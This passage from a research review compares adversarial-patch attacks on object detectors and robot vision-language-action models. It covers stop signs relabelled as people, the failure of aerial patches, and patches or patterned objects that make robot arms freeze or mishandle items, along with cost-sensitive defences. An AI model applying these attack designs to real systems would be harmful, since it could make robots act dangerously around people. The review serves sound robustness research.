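| Missed object | The attacker accepts either a missed or a mislabelled detergent. | The attacker accepts only a missed detergent. |
| Invented object | The detector reports any object on an empty table. | The detector reports a cup on an empty table. |

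By this reading, an attack is error-specific if it must make the detector miss an object entirely. For example, a thief who wants a bottle to go unnoticed gains nothing if the shop's camera mistakes it for another product. Most papers nevertheless call such attacks "untargeted", because the attacker doesn't choose a class from the detector's list. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) includes a table of earlier work that lists two such attacks as untargeted, a printed patch that hides people and a translucent lens sticker that hides stop signs. The table lists the original adversarial patch of 2017 as targeted, because it made image classifiers return a chosen class. That patch had a 93% success rate when printed and viewed from one metre.

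That original patch did not work on detectors. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, attribute this to the number of candidate regions a patch has to affect, which is about 20,000 per image for the detector Faster R-CNN. Their own patch, typically 40 × 40 pixels in a corner of the image file, attacks the bounding boxes as well as the labels. The untargeted version stops the detector from locating objects correctly. The targeted version makes the detector report the patch as an object of a chosen class, such as "tv", and miss the real objects rather than relabel them.

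Liu and colleagues measured the damage with mean average precision (mAP), a score that falls when a detector misses objects, invents them or places boxes badly. Without a patch, Faster R-CNN scored 75.1% and YOLO, another detector, scored 65.7%. Averaging their results for the 20 classes gives 2.9% for Faster R-CNN and 3.4% for YOLO with the untargeted patch, and 1.4% and 1.8% with the targeted one. Some of the averages printed in the paper are lower. The targeted patch did slightly more damage, but mAP does not measure how often the detectors gave the patch its intended label. All these tests were digital.

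Mean average precision can also exaggerate an attack's effect. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show images in which a patch reduces the score to almost zero although the detector still finds every person. The detector draws several small boxes instead of one good box, or a box that covers only part of the body. A car would still brake for such a detection, so they count a person as hidden only if no box overlaps the person. For one earlier patch, the success rate against the detector YOLOv3 was 52% by the usual criterion and 36% by theirs. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of images with at least one hidden person. The stricter rule suits a braking car better than a robot arm, which may fail to grasp an object if the box covers only half of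 it.

### Stop signs that became people and balls

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) tested error-generic and error-specific attacks on Faster R-CNN with printed stop signs. Several candidate regions can cover the same sign, so they averaged the loss over these regions as well as over backgrounds and transformations. They also penalised differences from a normal sign and changed only its red part, so that people could still read the word "stop". They designed one sign to be detected as a person, another to be detected as a sports ball, and an untargeted sign only to avoid detection as a stop sign.

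Indoors, they photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 and 12 metres) away. In this table, a missed sign counts as an error:

| Sign | Detected as the target class | Any error |
|---|---|---|
| Target "person" | 87% | 93% |
| Target "sports ball" | 40% | 93% |
| Untargeted | – | 73% |

From 20 feet or more, the detector always labeled the sports-ball sign a sports ball. At 15 feet or less, it usually labeled the sign a cake, which meets the error-generic goal but not the error-specific one. All three signs worked poorly at the steepest viewing angle, 60 degrees, which Chen and colleagues had not simulated.

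The untargeted sign caused fewer errors than the two targeted signs, although its goal was easier. The detector mostly labelled it a clock at medium distances, but recognised it as a stop sign at 25 and 40 feet. As with MultiTargeted, aiming at one class can be a better way to cause any error. The evidence is thin, because there was only one sign per goal and the gap between 93% and 73% is three photographs. Less conspicuous versions of the two targeted signs were detected as their target class in only 13% and 27% of the photographs.

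Chen and colleagues also filmed the signs from a car that approached at 5 to 15 miles per hour:

| Sign | Frames | Target class | Other label | No detection | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target "person" | 405 | 190 | 0 | 214 | 1 |
| Target "sports ball" | 445 | 160 | 1 (apple and sports ball) | 284 | 0 |
| Untargeted | 367 | – | 6 (bird) | 361 | 0 |

The untargeted sign succeeded in every frame if a missed sign counts as a success, but in only 1.6% of frames if the detector must give it a wrong label. The detector almost never recognised the other two signs as stop signs, but it assigned them their target classes in only 47% and 36% of frames.

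Seven other detectors were harder to fool. Six detected the untargeted sign in all 15 indoor photographs, and the seventh detected it in 12. The person sign worked better against them, and three of the seven detected a stop sign in at most four photographs.

Some of these errors are also partly reasonable. The sports-ball sign looks as if someone painted a ball in its upper right corner, which is where the detector reported one. Chen and colleagues concede that this "might seem unfair". Tests of this kind of attack should compare it with an ordinary picture of the target object, which might produce the same label.

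### Printed patches seen from the air

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports the clearest failure of a patch attack. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at the RAND Corporation, attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, three of them adapted to aerial or satellite images. When added digitally to images, the larger patches reduced mean average precision from 0.45 to zero on one model and from 0.71 to 0.02 on another. The researchers then printed patches up to four feet (1.2 metres) wide, put them on a Jeep and on the ground in the Californian desert, and filmed them with a drone, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They found no frame in which a patch hid the Jeep or created false objects.

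Mobile phone photographs of the printed patches, taken at close range, did produce false detections. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the main problem. For the satellite-trained model, 160 pixels correspond to 48 metres on the ground, about 40 times the width of the printed patch. In a digital test, shrinking the patch or the image to 89.5% of its size removed the effect.

Their attack was not strong. They averaged over sizes for only one patch, which also failed, and simulated no other changes of view. The detectors were also poorly suited to the desert scenes. The study is therefore good evidence that digital success does not predict physical success, but weaker evidence that a better-prepared attack would fail. It cannot show whether printing does more to weaken attacks that hide objects or attacks that invent them, because the printed patches did neither.

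Shrestha and colleagues prepared more carefully by measuring the colours their printer could produce, limiting the patch to the size of a vehicle's roof panel, and removing detail too fine for a camera at altitude to record. The printable colours were about 46% less vivid than those a designer might assume. Restricting the patch to these colours weakened the attack on two of four detectors but strengthened it on three of six models that outline vehicles, so limited colour alone does not explain why patches fail.

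The patches had very little effect on the detectors even in simulation, raising the failure rate by at most 2.6 percentage points over an ordinary design of the same size. RetinaNet, one of these detectors, failed on 5.3% of vehicles with the patch and 3.4% with the ordinary design, even though the attack had used its internals. Much of the patches' apparent success came from covering part of the vehicle's roof.

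Shrestha and colleagues then put printed decals on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from a proportionally shorter distance. None of the attacks succeeded, so they calculate that the true success rate is at most 13.3%. At 95% confidence, that limit corresponds to about 21 failed attempts. The success rate in simulation was 12.1%, so the test was too small to show whether printing had made the attack less effective.

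*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports better results for the attacker. In aerial videos of cars in a car park and a side street, printed patches lowered the detector's objectness score, its confidence that any object is present, to between 20% and 75% of its normal value. A reduction to 20% would probably hide a car, but a reduction to 75% might not. The patch placement that worked best in image files did not work best outdoors, another sign that digital tests are a poor guide to physical performance.

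### Conditions that favour one goal over the other

Distance also weakens patches on the ground, because the patch covers fewer pixels. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision with a printed patch in view rose from 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres, and the attack also weakened in brighter light. Patches hide people more reliably at shorter range. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports high success rates for volunteers who wore printed patches 24 centimetres square, with 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle.

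Na and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of goals, although they used a fixed camera above a mock shop shelf and not a robot. They attacked the detector YOLOv5 with full knowledge of the model and measured each printed patch over 150 video frames. Creating and altering succeeded only if the detector reported the chosen product. The ranges in the table are for patches that started from two different patterns:

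| Attack | Snacks, image files | Snacks, printed | Fruit, image files | Fruit, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 91% | 69.1% | 91–95% | 77.6% |
| Creating | 33–35% | 24.0% | 45–48% | 44.6% |
| Altering | 18% | 10.1% | 21–23% | 10.2% |

Altering lost about half its success rate when the patches were printed and tested on the shelf instead of in image files, while hiding lost about a fifth. An altering patch has to suppress the original label and also produce the new one. It often did only the first, so the detector missed the object. Creating has no original label to suppress, which may be why it lost little on the fruit. The choice of targets could also explain part of the difference, because the digital tests covered every class and the printed tests only five. Success varied widely by target. Altering reached 59% for one fruit in image files, but some printed patches never produced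 their target.

The creating attacks may have worked partly because the patches resembled the target product. The patches tended to take on its colours, which Na and colleagues deliberately encouraged. Their control was a patch of random noise, which hardly affected the detector on the shelf. They did not test whether a photograph of an orange would create a false detection of an orange just as well.

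A chosen label was far harder to produce when the attacker did not know the detector. Na and colleagues computed patches on Faster R-CNN, then pasted them into image files to attack YOLOv5. The patches hid the object about 50% to 56% of the time, but made YOLOv5 label it as the chosen product only about 1% of the time. That second rate rose to between 5% and 10% when they instead used a substitute model trained on YOLOv5's outputs. Random noise hid 34% to 39% of the objects in these image files, so part of the hiding rate was due to covering the objects.

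An attacker can make a classifier output a chosen label even outdoors. The near-infrared attack on traffic signs did so in most frames filmed from a car, although the attacker could query the classifier beforehand.

Printed patches have also disrupted a real robot's manipulation tasks, according to *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026). The models in that test output movements instead of class names, so the definitions of error-generic and error-specific attacks need some changes to apply to them.

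## Which errors matter to a robot, and attacks on robots that output actions

The iCub researchers considered recognition errors more worrying in robots than in other software. A robot that mistakes a bottle of detergent for a cup might set it on the dinner table, while the same mistake in a photo album harms nobody. But a wrong label can do harm only through the action that follows it, and often the robot would have done the same thing with the correct label, or someone has time to stop it.

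### From a wrong label to a wrong action

A robot that clears all the crockery into one cupboard does the same thing with a cup as with a plate, so confusing the two is harmless. Even when the label affects the action, the robot may fail to act, as the household robot in *Not What You Asked For* usually did.

Later frames can also correct an error before it matters. The iCub does this by voting over frames, and an arm that has started towards the wrong object can turn back once the right label returns. These corrections help little against a sticker, which stays in view, and they can't help once the robot has poured something out.

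The iCub asks a person to confirm each name, which works in a teaching session, but a robot that asked about every object would save its owner little work. If it asked only when it was unsure, a high-confidence attack would get past the check. A safer rule would depend on the action. For example, the robot could ask before it puts anything near food, however confident it is.

Not every wrong action is dangerous. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *ANNIE* that many studies treat any malfunction as a safety problem, although a robot that fails at its task or stops may harm nobody. They grade errors using ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work alongside people. The worst violation is bringing a dangerous tool too close to a person, followed by moving too fast and then by touching a forbidden object. Their attacks on two models that turn camera images into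 movements succeeded 52%, 67% and 50% of the time in these three categories. Attacks can therefore make a robot dangerous, but these attacks targeted dangerous movements directly, not by making the robot misname an object. They support the iCub researchers' argument better for robots that output actions than for the iCub itself.

### Mistaking one cup for another

How often a wrong label changes the robot's action depends on the list of classes. In iCubWorld28, 3 of the 27 wrong labels for a given cup belong to other cups. If an attack produced wrong labels at random, about 11% of its errors on cups would still be labels for other cups.

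An error-generic attack tends towards the class that is easiest to reach, which for a cup is probably another cup. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, found a similar pattern in handwritten digits. They trained a network to resist all errors equally, then checked which errors they could rule out mathematically for changes up to a given size. For 10% of the nines, they could not rule out a change that would make the network answer 4, which looks similar. The corresponding figure for ones being classified as 9 was 0.26%.

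This could make an error-generic attack look much more harmful than it is. Suppose an attack reduces accuracy on cup images to 20%, and three quarters of the wrong answers are other cups. The robot still recognizes a cup in 80% of the images. With random errors, the figure would be 29%. Melis and colleagues did not report which labels replaced the true ones, so their curves don't show how many errors would have changed what a robot did.

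An error-specific attacker avoids the problem by choosing a target of a different kind, as with the detergent and the cup. Confusing two cups can also matter if the owner has asked for a particular one.

### Putting a cost on each error

Zhang and Evans record how much each error matters in a cost matrix, C. The entry C_jk is the harm done if an attacker makes the model mistake an object of class j for one of class k. The following costs are invented, for a robot that puts crockery in a kitchen cupboard and detergent under the sink:

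| True class | Answer: cup | Answer: plate | Answer: detergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plate | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Detergent | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose one attack makes the robot confuse the cup and the plate with each other but still recognize the detergent. The robot is right about one object in three, and the cost is zero. Another attack makes the robot mistake the detergent for a cup but still recognize the other two objects. The robot is right about two objects in three, but the cost is 10. Ranking the attacks by accuracy would wrongly make the first look more harmful.

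The matrix can describe error-generic attacks, error-specific attacks and everything between them. The detergent row above describes an error-generic attack because every wrong class has the same cost, while the cup row describes an error-specific one because only one class has a positive cost. However, these are the owner's costs, and an attacker may want something else. For example, a prankster might be satisfied if the robot put a cup under the sink.

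Zhang and Evans use the matrix to train a network that puts its effort into preventing the costly errors. For each training image of true class y, they calculate a number J_k for every wrong class k. This is a guaranteed lower limit on how far the true class's score stays above that of class k, whatever an attacker does within the budget. If J_k is positive, no permitted change can make the network prefer class k to the true class. Training then minimises the ordinary loss on unaltered images plus a penalty:

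α · log(1 + Σ_k C_yk · exp(−J_k))

The constant α sets the weight of the penalty. An error with no cost drops out of the sum, so the network can remain vulnerable to it. With a cost of 10, the logarithm is about 3.3 if J_k is −1 and about 0.4 if J_k is 3, so training pushes J_k upwards.

They compared this with an earlier method that treats all errors alike. An attacker could change each pixel value of a handwritten digit by up to a fifth of its range. The table gives the share of relevant test images for which they could not rule out a costly error:

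| Errors that count | All errors treated alike | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|
| A 4 taken for a 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| Any other digit taken for a 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| An 8 taken for any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| An even digit taken for any other digit | 13.13% | 9.44% |

Across all such tasks, the share fell by roughly 30% to 90%, while accuracy on unaltered digits stayed about the same. It generally fell more when fewer errors counted. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where the attacker was allowed much smaller changes, the share of frog images that an attacker might get misclassified as birds fell from 19.9% to 1.2%.

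Their measure for costs of different sizes adds up the costs of all the wrong classes that they cannot rule out for an image. In the example above, a detergent that might be mistaken for either a cup or a plate would count as 20, although the robot can make only one of these mistakes at a time. For a robot, the largest cost in the row would be a better measure of the worst case.

The method was also limited to small networks, as Zhang and Evans acknowledge. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, developed a version for larger ones. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the correct answer has probability p_A across the noisy copies and a costly wrong answer has probability p_B, no change smaller than this ℓ2 distance can produce that wrong answer:

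r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal distribution. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a recogniser labels 80% of the noisy copies "detergent3", 16% "detergent1" and 2% "cup3". The guaranteed distance is 0.46 against any error but 0.72 against "cup3". Xin and colleagues prove that the guaranteed distance against one chosen error is at least as large as the distance against a group of errors that includes it, which is at least as large as the distance against any error. A robot's owner who cares about only a few errors can therefore often guarantee a larger distance against them without changing the network.

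### How a robot's movements become classes

A vision-language-action (VLA) model outputs movements rather than object names, so its errors are wrong movements. OpenVLA, which many studies attack, takes a camera image and an instruction, outputs the robot arm's next small movement, then repeats this with a new image. Each action has seven parts, or degrees of freedom: a change of position along each of three axes, a rotation about each axis, and whether the gripper is open or closed.

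OpenVLA is built on a language model, which chooses its output from a fixed list of words or word parts. To make movements fit this scheme, OpenVLA's designers divided the range of each movement into 256 equal bins. At every step, the model chooses a bin for each degree of freedom, in effect solving several classification problems, and a short program converts the bins back into movements.

The definitions of the two goals therefore still apply. The true class is the bin that matches the movement in a recorded demonstration, and the other 255 bins are the wrong classes. But bins are ordered, unlike cups and plates. According to *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024), moving to the next bin changes the command by only about 0.007, or about 0.4% of the full range. Such a shift counts as an error but barely changes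 how the arm moves.

Even a large departure from the demonstration may be harmless, because an arm can reach a can by many routes. Some VLA models, such as π0, generate continuous movements instead of choosing bins. An attacker who wants such a model to produce a specific movement has to decide how close the robot must come to that movement for the attack to count as a success.

### Four ways to ask for a wrong movement

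Wang and colleagues optimised adversarial patches for OpenVLA with four objectives. They averaged each objective over many images, randomly rotating and skewing the patch.

The Untargeted Manipulation Attack (UMA) is an ordinary error-generic attack, adapted from attacks on image classifiers as a baseline. It lowers the probability of the correct bin, regardless of which bin replaces it.

The Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) pushes the robot's movement towards the end of the range farthest from the correct movement. It minimises the squared distance between that end and the average bin position, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the correct bin is 100, the far end is bin 256. A patch that shifts all the probability from bin 100 to bin 101 fully achieves UMA's goal but lowers UADA's loss only from 0.371 to 0.367. The loss reaches zero when all the probability is on bin 256.

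UADA has a definite target in every frame, but the correct movement determines that target rather than the attacker, so UADA does not fit either goal neatly. It is easier to understand as an attack on a cost matrix in which the cost grows with the distance between bins. Zhang and Evans tried a similar matrix on digits, with cheque forgery in mind, and set the cost of a forged digit to the square of its difference from the true one. Cost-sensitive training cut the average cost from 2.2 to 0.9 when only increases counted. Nobody appears to have tried this defence on the bins of a VLA model.

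The Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) scores the three changes of position together, rewarding movements that point away from the intended direction and penalising those that stay close to it.

The Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA) is error-specific. It raises the probability of the same chosen bin in every frame. The experiments used the value 0, which apparently means no movement, since the attacked arm moved less along the chosen axis.

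To test the patches, Wang and colleagues used LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. They optimised one group of patches on a version of OpenVLA trained on recordings of real robots, then tested them on versions adapted to LIBERO. The attacks in this table all targeted movement along the three axes, and each rate is an average over four sets of ten tasks:

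| Patch | Movement that the attacker wants | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.5% |
| Random noise | – | 28.3% |
| UMA | Any wrong bin | 78.8% |
| UADA | The farthest bin | 100% |
| UPA | A wrong direction | 70.7% |
| TMA | A chosen bin | 86.6% |

The error-specific attack, TMA, caused more failures than two of the three untargeted ones, which is possible because the table counts failed tasks and not wrong bins. TMA targets the same value in every frame, so its errors can add up, while UMA can meet its objective with small errors, which may cancel out. Wang and colleagues observed that UMA caused only small deviations in the arm's path.

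A larger deviation does not always cause more failures, either. With these patches, UPA moved the commands by 26.9% of the greatest possible error on average and UMA by 23.8%, yet UMA made more tasks fail. The comparison is approximate, since the deviations seem to come from recordings of real robots and the failures from simulation.

Some movements also matter less than others. In tests with patches made on a simulation-trained model, TMA caused at least 99% of tasks to fail when it controlled any one of the three position axes. When it controlled only rotation about the first axis, 67.6% failed. Wang and colleagues explain that many tasks do not depend on this rotation, so an attacker can make the robot rotate as intended and the robot can still finish its task.

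The high failure rates depend on how closely the attacked models resemble the one used to make the patch. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested UMA, UADA and TMA patches made using the real-data model on OpenVLA-OFT, a newer and more accurate version of OpenVLA. The robot still completed 65% to 91% of its tasks, compared with 97% to 98% without a patch. Their own patch, designed mainly to disturb the features inside the model instead of aiming to cause a particular movement, lowered success to 40% on one version of OpenVLA-OFT and to 62% on another.

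Wang and colleagues also tested a UADA patch on a real robot arm, a UR10e with a fixed webcam. In 100 trials of grasping, placing and other handling tasks, the attack succeeded just over 43% of the time. They do not report how often the same arm failed without the patch. In simulation, the unattacked robot failed at almost a quarter of its tasks, so ordinary mistakes could account for part of the 43%.

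### Whether the robot did what the attacker chose

A failed task does not show that an error-specific attack worked. If the attacker wants the arm to stay still and the arm instead throws a cup off the table, the task fails but the attacker has not caused the chosen action. The TMA results do not include an equivalent of the target hit rate.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) evaluate an attack they call DURA with a measure they call attack precision. This is the share of steps in a run in which the robot's action matches the one the attacker chose, averaged over all runs.

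DURA also makes its patches look like ordinary pictures. It starts from an ordinary picture, adds noise, and uses a diffusion model to remove the noise gradually. After each step, it adjusts the picture so that the robot's predicted action moves closer to the target. In the white-box version, the attacker computes this adjustment from the gradient of the VLA model. In the black-box version, the attacker tries many slightly different patches and observes only the resulting actions, which takes about 205,000 queries per patch at the default setting.

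With OpenVLA in simulation, the robot's actions matched the chosen one as follows:

| Condition | Steps that match the chosen action | Range across the four sets of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 25.0% | 19–32% |
| Black-box patch | 67.3% | 48–84% |
| White-box patch | 82.0% | 61–99% |

The chosen action in this test was to stay still. The unattacked robot also stayed still in a quarter of its steps, presumably because it pauses during normal work or gets stuck. Without this baseline, readers could mistake those pauses for effects of the attack.

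The white-box patch made every task fail in all four sets, but in one set the robot performed the chosen action in only 61% of its steps. An attack can therefore make every task fail with only fairly loose control over what the robot does.

Han and colleagues also checked whether any picture in the same place would have disturbed the robot. They reprinted the failure rates for UMA, UADA, UPA and TMA and added a test with an ordinary, unoptimised patch, which raised the failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%. The black-box patch from the real-data model raised it to 79.3%, so about 16 of the 56 percentage points it added could come from the mere presence of a patch. For the ordinary patch, Han and colleagues reported only task failure, not how often the robot stayed still, and an unfamiliar picture might well make it pause.

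They then put a printed patch in view of a Franka arm that was placing a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch appeared, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back, which is good evidence that the patch caused the stops. They also made the arm move forward when it should not have. They give no success rates for the real arm.

### Patches and objects in front of real robots

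Two other studies from 2026 report success rates for real robots. One is *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one that designed UADA. It assumes that an attacker can watch only the first few dozen frames of a task and must then make one fixed patch for the rest. The patch draws the model's attention away from the objects in the instruction and pushes the arm towards a sharp turn. The researchers printed the patch 18 centimetres wide and set it up facing the camera of a robot arm running OpenVLA.

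Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used a ball with a radius of 3 centimetres instead of a patch. They optimised its surface pattern in simulation, using only the outputs of two VLA models, RDT and Pi0 (another spelling of π0). Then they 3D-printed the ball and placed it in front of a two-armed robot:

| Model and task | Attack | Success without the attack | Success with the attack |
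|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, putting a bottle in a pot | Printed patch | 72% | 12% |
| OpenVLA, moving a toy tiger between bowls | Printed patch | 58% | 8% |
| RDT, average of five tasks | Patterned ball | 43.2% | 17.6% |
| Pi0, average of five tasks | Patterned ball | 60.2% | 28.4% |

The first two rows use 50 trials per condition, so chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. On the real robot, success fell by about 26 and 32 percentage points. Yang and colleagues write that it fell by 81.4% and 82.2%, but these figures are the share of the simulated effect that remained on the real robot.

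Neither study reports a test with an ordinary patch or a plain ball, and this matters more for the ball. In simulations for *One Patch, Many Policies* (November 2026), a patch of random colours under an object reduced one model's success by 33 points, from 95.5% to 62.3%. Success on four other models fell by between 6 and 17 points. The comparison is rough because the random patch was 25 centimetres wide, much larger than the ball, but it shows that an unfamiliar object can reduce success as much as the ball did, even without an optimised pattern. The falls of 60 and 50 points with the printed patch are harder to explain this way.

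These attacks are also relevant to the objection that later frames correct an error. In the 2026 patch study's simulations, UPA pushed the arm off course only briefly, and the robot usually recovered. The study's own patch kept disturbing the arm until many tasks failed. It worked less well on short tasks with little room for movement, where the robot could correct small deviations before the end. New images therefore give a robot a chance to recover, but each one also contains the patch.

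*One Patch, Many Policies* lets the attacker choose which object to disrupt, by placing a patch under it, but not how the robot moves. The patch makes the features from which the model computes its actions as different as possible from their normal values. The researchers optimised it on FastWAM, a model trained both to control the robot and to predict how the scene will change, and reused it on four other models.

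For the main test, they used six simulated tasks in which the robot has to move two objects. The patch had always been under the first object during optimisation. They moved it under the second without changing its pattern and ran each of the five models 60 times with each of two versions of the patch. The robots completed only 10 of 300 runs with one version and 7 of 300 with the other. They still handled the first object successfully in 253 of the 290 failures with one version and 265 of the 293 with the other. Videos showed that most failures happened while the robot was handling the second object.

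This attack is error-generic with respect to the action, because the attacker does not choose what the robot does wrong. The attacker does choose which object the robot mishandles, which resembles attack specificity, the choice of which inputs should fail. The test is also limited because a robot that handles the objects in order will often finish the first before anything goes wrong with the second. A stronger test would put the patch under the first object and check whether the robot could still handle the second.

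The patch's position clearly matters, though. FastWAM completed 35% of its tasks with one version of the patch under an object, compared with 76% to 85% when the same patch lay elsewhere on the table. The paper's main text gives no success rates for the trials with printed patches on a real robot, and its evidence that an attacker can select the object comes from simulation.
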